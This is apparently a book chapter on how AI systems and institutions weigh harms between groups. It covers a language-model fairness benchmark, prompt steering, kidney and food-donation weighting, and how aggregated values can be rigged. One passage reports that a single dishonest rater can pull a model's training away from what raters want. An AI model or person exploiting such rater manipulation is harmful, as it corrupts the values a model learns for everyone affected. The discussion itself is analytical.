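In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign maths problems and factual questions to twelve smaller models, some much better at them than others. Each task represented an opportunity to work. Efficiency was the number of successes relative to cost, and fairness was one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a fairness of 1 meant everyone got the same number of tasks. The overall score was efficiency multiplied by fairness.

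| Who assigned the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: whoever has had the best returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, putting total output ahead of equality, but the figures don't really support this. A simple rule achieved an efficiency of 122, and none of the 20 models reached 70. A model that weighed only output should have done much better. The models seem to have produced unequal outcomes without being especially efficient. Random assignment had a higher overall score than 15 of them.

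One reason is that some models relied too much on reputation. Each worker started with a public rating, and models that people rate highly as chatbots tended to keep giving tasks to well-rated workers even when those workers' results were mediocre. In a system that allocated jobs to people, this would give more opportunities to those who already had prestige.

The researchers then tried to influence ten of the models through their instructions. Threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, and so did promising rewards for equality. Efficiency fell by about 6 points with threats and 7 with rewards. Appeals to evidence raised fairness by 0.03, and appeals to the value of fairness raised it by 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to threats, with its fairness rising by 0.23 and its efficiency falling by about 18 points.

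The experiment shows that a few sentences in a model's instructions can change who gets what, even if the model itself stays the same. An auditor who tests a model without the instructions a company gives it may therefore measure the wrong weights. The experiment does not show that a group could threaten a model into favouring it, because all the threats were aimed at equality and came from whoever wrote the model's instructions, not from one of the workers. The workers were also software, so no real person lost wages.

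### What stays the same across methods

Across tasks, models generally rank saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. This is the most stable result and the least controversial. Their ranking of groups is less stable, and the exact exchange rates vary so much that a figure such as "ten to one" means little without the question that produced it.

Even the direction of the bias depends on the kind of decision. When GPT-4o had to choose between lives, it gave more weight to people from poorer countries. When other models recommended scans or put a price on an hour of someone's time, they tended to favor richer people. Models may draw on writing about injustice when they compare nationalities directly, and on ordinary practice, in which money buys better service, when they answer practical questions. The studies tested different models, so this explanation is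 only a guess. Still, a company can't use reassuring answers about the value of human lives as evidence that its medical assistant treats poor patients fairly.

Reasoning seems to make treatment more equal. Mazeika saw exchange rates move towards 1 when models reasoned first, and Shi and colleagues found that treatment became less equal when they cut reasoning short. DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it had to explain each choice in a single sentence. The results agree even though the first study compared the values of lives and the second compared numbers of tasks. A company that shortens a model's reasoning to save money should check whether this changes whom the model favours.

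The best way to test a particular system is to keep its real task and instructions and change only the detail that shouldn't matter. A grid operator could give its model a past shortage, swap the two districts' names and incomes but not the harms, and see whether the model moves the blackout. Repeating this over many cases, with the districts listed in both orders, would show how often the swap changes the decision. Varying the size of the harms would show how large the difference in harm must be before the swap no longer changes the decision.

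Testing whether political pressure has changed a model is easier, because the tester can give the old and new versions the same cases. Quirks of wording that affect both versions equally will cancel out. A difference could still arise because the new version interprets the question differently, so the comparison is worth repeating in several tasks. If the new version gives less weight to the same group in all of them, the company should have to explain why.

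## Who should set the weights, and how to shield them from pressure

A council that no longer trusts its grid operator to resist phone calls from North could take away the operator's control of the harm weights. But insulation, meaning an arrangement that stops a group's power from altering its harm weight, still requires some person or body to set the weights. If the council sets them, North's residents' association will lobby the council. If a committee of engineers sets them instead, the association can lobby the committee, and the engineers will have preferences of their own.

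Kasy thinks the most important fact about an AI system is who controls its objective. Companies exist mainly to make a profit, so Kasy doubts the common assumption in AI ethics that managers and engineers will do the right thing once they understand the harm. A company will protect outsiders when that helps it avoid a lawsuit, a boycott or a new regulation, but its ethics code won't make it do much more. Kasy wants the people a system affects to share control of what it maximises, through workplaces and local bodies as well as national elections. They would also need some control over the data and computers behind it. For example, residents who vote on a grid's objective can't tell whether the operator followed it if they can't see who lost power last winter.

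Kasy expects change to come from unions, journalists, campaigners, courts and regulators, who can strike, organise boycotts, sue or pass laws. Most of these are forms of constituency pressure, and the groups that can apply it are often not the ones with the most to lose. A migrant farm worker, for example, can't boycott a benefits agency. The case for shared control is strong, but outside pressure alone will divide that control unevenly.

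### Publishing the weights

The simplest way to shield the weights from pressure is to publish them and forbid changes between scheduled reviews. If a councillor then asks for harms to northerners to count 1.3 times as much, an employee can refuse, and an auditor would notice if the employee made the change.

The councillor could instead ask the operator to raise the estimated harm to each northerner from 2 units to slightly more than 2.4, which would move the blackout to South without changing any weights. The operator therefore has to publish its estimates too, and record who changed them and on what evidence.

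Fixed weights also preserve mistakes. The old boundaries for sharing livers were public and stable, but they gave patients on one side a lasting advantage over patients on the other. An expiry date would help. If weights lapse after five years unless renewed, a group that benefits from an error can't keep its advantage just by blocking change.

### Forbidden traits

A rule can also forbid a system from using certain facts about people. In 2017, the German ethics commission on automated driving prohibited software from distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. It still allowed general programming to reduce the number of injuries. A 2021 German law made a similar ban binding on self-driving vehicles.

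The Moral Machine, an online game, collected about 40 million decisions about imaginary crashes. Players tended to spare the young over the old and, less strongly, people of high social status over people of low status. A carmaker that copied these preferences would have built in some of the judgements that made the Seattle dialysis committee notorious.

Bans are easier to get round outside a car, where a system has more data. A delivery firm that is barred from using its customers' incomes can use their postcodes instead. One response is to test the results for discrimination, but Kasy points out that the usual tests take the decision-maker's goal for granted. Predictive parity, for example, requires that the people a system selects turn out equally well in each group. Suppose a clinic's software admits only patients whose treatment will be profitable, and predicts this perfectly. If it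 admits 90% of rich patients and 10% of poor ones, it still passes the test, because everyone it admits from either group is profitable.

A ban can also force a system to ignore real differences in harm. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die when hit by a car at a given speed, but the German rule prevents the car from taking age into account. The rule is probably still justified on the road, where age must be estimated from camera images in a fraction of a second and the estimate can easily be wrong. The same ban could do a lot of harm in a hospital, where doctors know how age affects a treatment.

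### Separate teams

Companies can bar staff who deal with advertisers or politicians from setting the weights. With that separation, a different team at Facebook could have judged the hate speech proposal without a memo on how conservatives would react, and Meta's sales staff could not have put valuable advertisers on a cross-check list.

This stops direct interference, but both teams still answer to the same chief executive, who sets their budgets and can replace their managers. A team that knows its last head lost the job over an expensive decision will feel pressure to avoid another one, even if nobody tells it to. Fixed terms and a budget set several years ahead would make the team more independent, though a company under financial pressure may drop both.

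Separation can also deprive the team of useful information. Sales staff hear about errors that nobody else notices, and policy staff may know that a phrase is a slur in one country and harmless in another. They can send this evidence in writing, through the same channel as everyone else, without recommending a decision.

### Citizens' panels

A panel chosen by lot avoids the advantage Olson described, since a group doesn't have to organise to be on it. Panels have already considered similar questions. In 2002 NICE, the public body that advises England's National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people chosen to reflect the population. Drawing partly on the council's advice, NICE later adopted guidelines that ruled out favouring patients for their income, social class or role in life. NICE could consider age where it was evidence of how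 much a treatment would help.

But whoever chooses the panel's questions and expert witnesses strongly influences its answers. A small panel can also miss a small group. If 5% of the population stammers, a random panel of 30 has about a 21% chance of including nobody who stammers. Organisers can invite members of small groups as witnesses, but then someone has to decide which groups to invite.

Panels are slow and expensive as well, so they suit general rules better than daily decisions. No panel could meet during a power shortage.

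### Appeals

All these arrangements operate before a decision. An appeal lets somebody challenge the decision afterwards and can reveal harms no designer thought of, such as those to the care home at the end of the cul-de-sac.

Appeals favour people who know that a system harmed them and have time to complain. Suppose software wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people in each of two towns. If 40 people appeal in the first town and 10 in the second, and all of them win, 60 people are still wrongly without benefits in the first town and 90 in the second. The agency could correct for this by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, and by reopening similar cases whenever an appeal exposes a general error.

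An appeal against a trade-off also affects the other group. If a southerner persuades a tribunal to keep South's power on, the blackout moves to North, whose residents may not know about the hearing. And an appeal comes too late for someone whose ventilator failed during the blackout.

### Comparing goals in pairs

Even a well-protected panel needs a way to turn its opinions into numbers. American transplant officials tried one in 2022, when they wanted to replace the categories used to allocate kidneys with a single score. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) describes how participants compared eight goals in 28 pairs. Each goal appeared as a type of patient, such as one who could no longer have dialysis or one who had waited 10 to 15 years. For each pair, participants chose which patient should have priority and rated the difference from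 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme).

To see how the answers become weights, suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as waiting time and six times as important as nearness to the donor, and waiting time three times as important as nearness.

| | Urgency | Waiting time | Nearness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| Waiting time | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 30% |
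| Nearness | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 10% |

One standard method is to multiply the three numbers in each row, take the cube root, and scale the results so that they add up to 100%. The cube roots here are 2.29, 1.14 and 0.38. The participant's answers are consistent because two times three is six. If the participant had said nine instead of six, no set of weights would fit all three answers, and the method would give 64%, 28% and 8% as a compromise.

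Each patient then gets a rating from 0 to 1 on each goal, and the patient's score is the weighted sum of those ratings. Suppose Ana is rated 0.9 for urgency, 0.2 for waiting and 0.5 for nearness, while Ben is rated 0.5, 1.0 and 0.9. With the weights in the table, Ben gets the kidney by 0.69 to 0.65. If urgency counted for 70% and waiting for 20%, Ana would get it by 0.72 to 0.64.

The exercise drew 431 people in eight weeks. About 65% worked at transplant hospitals and about 25% elsewhere in transplantation, medicine or research. The patient group, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives, made up 10%, and the general public 1%. Organisers had publicised the exercise on the network's website and at its regional and committee meetings, which hospital staff are much more likely to attend than people waiting for a kidney.

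Larkin acknowledges that the unadjusted result leans towards the views of hospital professionals, and also gives a version that weights six categories of participant equally. This raises the combined share of patients and the public from about 11% to 33%. But it also gives perhaps four members of the public the same influence as about 280 hospital staff, and it can't make up for the absence of patients who never heard of the exercise. Averaged across the six categories, medical urgency ranked first and nearness last, though the categories ranked the goals differently.

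Small details in the questions could also affect the answers. Four days after the exercise opened, the organisers changed the description of "a very nearby candidate" to tell participants to assume the other patient was a very long flight away.

Some participants considered what patients deserved instead of comparing harms. One argued that a patient who had previously donated a kidney was "most deserving of all on the waiting list". Another wanted to know whether patients' own behaviour had contributed to their medical urgency. A better reason to give past donors priority is that it makes donating safer and may encourage more people to do it. But a rating of 7 doesn't show which reason a participant had, so officials who don't want the weights to reflect what patients deserve would have to ask for reasons as well as ratings.

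The participants' answers didn't settle the policy. The kidney committee had given its own ratings and would choose which sets of weights to test in computer models. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, describes how, as the network developed scores for several organs, the weights became less a statement of values and more a set of settings that machine learning adjusted to find the best predicted combinations of efficiency and equity. This has an advantage, since people care more about who lives than about whether urgency counts for 30% or 35%. But it moves the value judgement to whoever decides which outcomes the software should look for, and far fewer people are likely to take part in that decision.

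### Voting on food donations

A charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, gave people a more direct role. Its volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff had chosen recipients by their own judgement, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Researchers used a framework called WeBuildAI to help staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors design software that would recommend recipients.

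Participants each answered at least 40 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty, size, time since their last delivery and a few other features. The researchers used the answers to build a model of each person's priorities, and some participants also wrote their own scoring rules. When a donation arrived, all 23 people's models would rank every possible recipient, and the software would combine the rankings with the Borda count, the points system described earlier.

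The researchers set each group's share of the vote by asking participants how much influence each group should have and averaging the answers. Staff got 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Of the 15 participants, 13 gave staff the largest share because they run the operation and know it best. All but one, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last.

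Three staff members took part, so each controlled about 15% of the vote. These shares reflect what participants knew more than what they had at stake. The people who eat the food had no share of their own, and the organisations that serve them often lacked reliable contact details for them.

Still, the results were encouraging. The researchers tested the software on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | Software |
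|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

This was a simulation, so it doesn't show whether every organisation could have accepted the food. A human dispatcher would also make the final choice from twelve recommendations. But fairness didn't mean longer drives in these data, contrary to the usual fear.

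The exercise also corrected an assumption that staff had drawn from complaints, which was that volunteers cared mainly about short journeys. The volunteers' models varied a lot. One staff member concluded that she had been hearing mostly from the people who minded long journeys.

As with the language models, people's weights depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote general rules but gave more weight to travel time when she chose between pairs. She decided that her choices were closer to what she believed in practice. Someone else might have kept the rules, and the method does not show which is right.

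### Rigging the sum

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, divides the choices behind any such exercise into three. Standing is whose values count, so the food charity's clients lacked it. Measurement is how a system learns what people value, for instance by asking them to compare pairs of options. Aggregation is how it combines the answers. Designers can't settle these choices by asking society, because society's answer depends on how they are made. To hold a vote on who should vote, for example, designers must first decide who may take part.

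Dishonest designers could ask loaded questions or count only their allies' views, but designers can also bias the result in ways that look proper. Giving each kidney participant equal weight is defensible, and so is giving each of the six categories equal weight. A committee could calculate both results, pick the rule that supports the policy it already wanted, and then justify that rule on principle. Choosing the rule before seeing the answers would prevent this. Publishing both results, as the kidney report did, at least lets readers see how the choice of rule affects the outcome.

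Outsiders can also hack the system, deceive its designers, spread false information, or discourage their opponents from taking part. In Baum's most extreme example, a country kills people who hold rival values, and a system designed to follow the values of everyone alive then adopts the killers' values. If AI systems ever gained standing, someone might make thousands of copies of one that agreed with them.

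Baum uses "manipulation" for any deliberate influence on the result, including good influences such as the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed who had standing, and ethics teaching, which changes what people value. Telling good influence from bad therefore requires a standard from outside the sum. Baum suggests, among other options, a hybrid system that mainly maximises people's welfare and follows their collective choices where this doesn't reduce welfare much. For harm weights, a hybrid might fix equal consideration in advance and let people decide matters such as how much priority to give the worst-off.

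When Baum wrote, systems that deliberately combined a society's values existed mainly in research. Language models already learn from many raters, however, and in 2025 Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that under existing methods a single dishonest rater can pull a model well away from what the raters as a whole want. They also proved that any method that removes the incentive to lie must, in the worst case, perform much worse than the best available policy.

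Suppose five people say that travel time should count for 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The average is 30%. If the last person says 100% instead, the average rises to 40%, but the median, the middle answer, stays at 30%. A system that uses the median gives people no reason to exaggerate, but it also gives no extra weight to a person who honestly gives an extreme answer because they have far more at stake than anyone else.

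### What developers publish

The companies that make language models usually write the rules for how their models should weigh harms themselves, without holding a vote, and some publish them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values. Two of these bear on people outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, while care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

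These aims are sensible, but they don't specify how much a stranger's harm counts against a user's benefit. Suppose a landlord asks for help scheduling building work that will wake either the tenants or the neighbours. A model can foresee both consequences, consider everyone's circumstances, and still have no weights to apply. Worked examples could fill the gap, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

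The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 goes into more detail about harm. Under it, Claude is meant to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they have consented to the risk, and how vulnerable they are. None of these factors depends on a group's wealth or influence. But the factors have no numerical weights, and Anthropic leaves the balance to Claude's judgement. Claude can therefore respond to details that no rule anticipated, but its weights are hard to check except by the kind of testing described in the previous section.

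Both companies have also written about their own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, listed protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and told models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that the statement of goals was not a direct instruction to the model. Anthropic's constitution says more explicitly that Claude should take account of legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people.

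A company can reasonably worry about being sued for what its model does, but its reputation suffers more when the people harmed have press or legal support. If a model is more careful not to offend a senator than a prisoner because the senator can do its maker more damage, then political power has influenced how the model weighs harms, through the company's self-interest. A developer could guard against this by letting reputational risk affect whether a model helps with a task at all, but not which of two groups it protects.

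Published rules also leave much of the control with customers. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that runs from the company to developers and then users, even when some people would disagree with the result. A grid operator that builds its software on such a model could instruct it to count northerners 1.3 times, and the model would have reason to comply unless one of OpenAI's own boundaries ruled it out. There is a good argument for this arrangement, since otherwise one company in San Francisco would set the weights for everybody's power cuts. But it means the people of South need to see the operator's instructions as well as OpenAI's rules.

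### General rules and private favours

The better an arrangement shields the weights from pressure, the harder it is for voters to correct them. If a committee of engineers holds the weights for ten years, the people of South can't vote it out when it makes a mistake. The engineers may also confuse their own outlook with impartiality. An outcry that the committee sees as interference may be the only way for outsiders to tell it something true, as when older Americans objected to the lower value assigned to their lives.

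This objection is a good reason not to hand the weights permanently to experts, but it doesn't require letting people change them through private pressure. An elected body can choose general rules in public without having the power to adjust a weight for a named group in private. Existing laws draw similar lines. The US Constitution lets Congress define crimes but forbids it to pass a law declaring a particular person guilty. Many countries also let politicians set the central bank's aims but don't let them order an interest-rate cut just before an election.

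For the grid, the council might vote that every resident's harm counts equally and that people who have recently lost power get some priority in the next shortage. That priority would go to North or South depending on which had recently lost power, and the councillors would have to defend it to both. They could change the rule later by another public vote, but they couldn't exempt one district by email.

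A determined group can still have a rule written in general terms that favours only itself. Some exceptions in the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 applied to a single company, which the law identified by details such as its date and place of incorporation rather than by name. A council could do the same with a rule protecting "any district with more than 9,000 residents and a concert hall". To catch such rules, the operator could test each proposal on past shortages before the vote and publish who would have gained and lost. If one district gains every time and nobody can point to a greater harm there, the rule gives that district an unjustified advantage.

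Even a general, public rule can be unfair. A rule that harm to people earning over $80,000 counts 1.3 times as much names nobody, and North's 10,000 residents could outvote South's 4,000 to pass it. Unlike a private phone call, an open debate gives southerners a chance to object and perhaps to go to court, but it doesn't guarantee that they will win. This is one reason to set some limits that an ordinary majority can't change, as constitutions do for basic rights. A council could then choose among impartial rules, which may differ in how much priority they give the worst-off, but it could not give a group extra weight for its income or votes.

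None of this has to slow an operator down in an emergency, because only the weights need a public vote. If the hospital in South loses its backup generator at midnight, the operator can immediately raise its estimate of the harm a power cut would do there.
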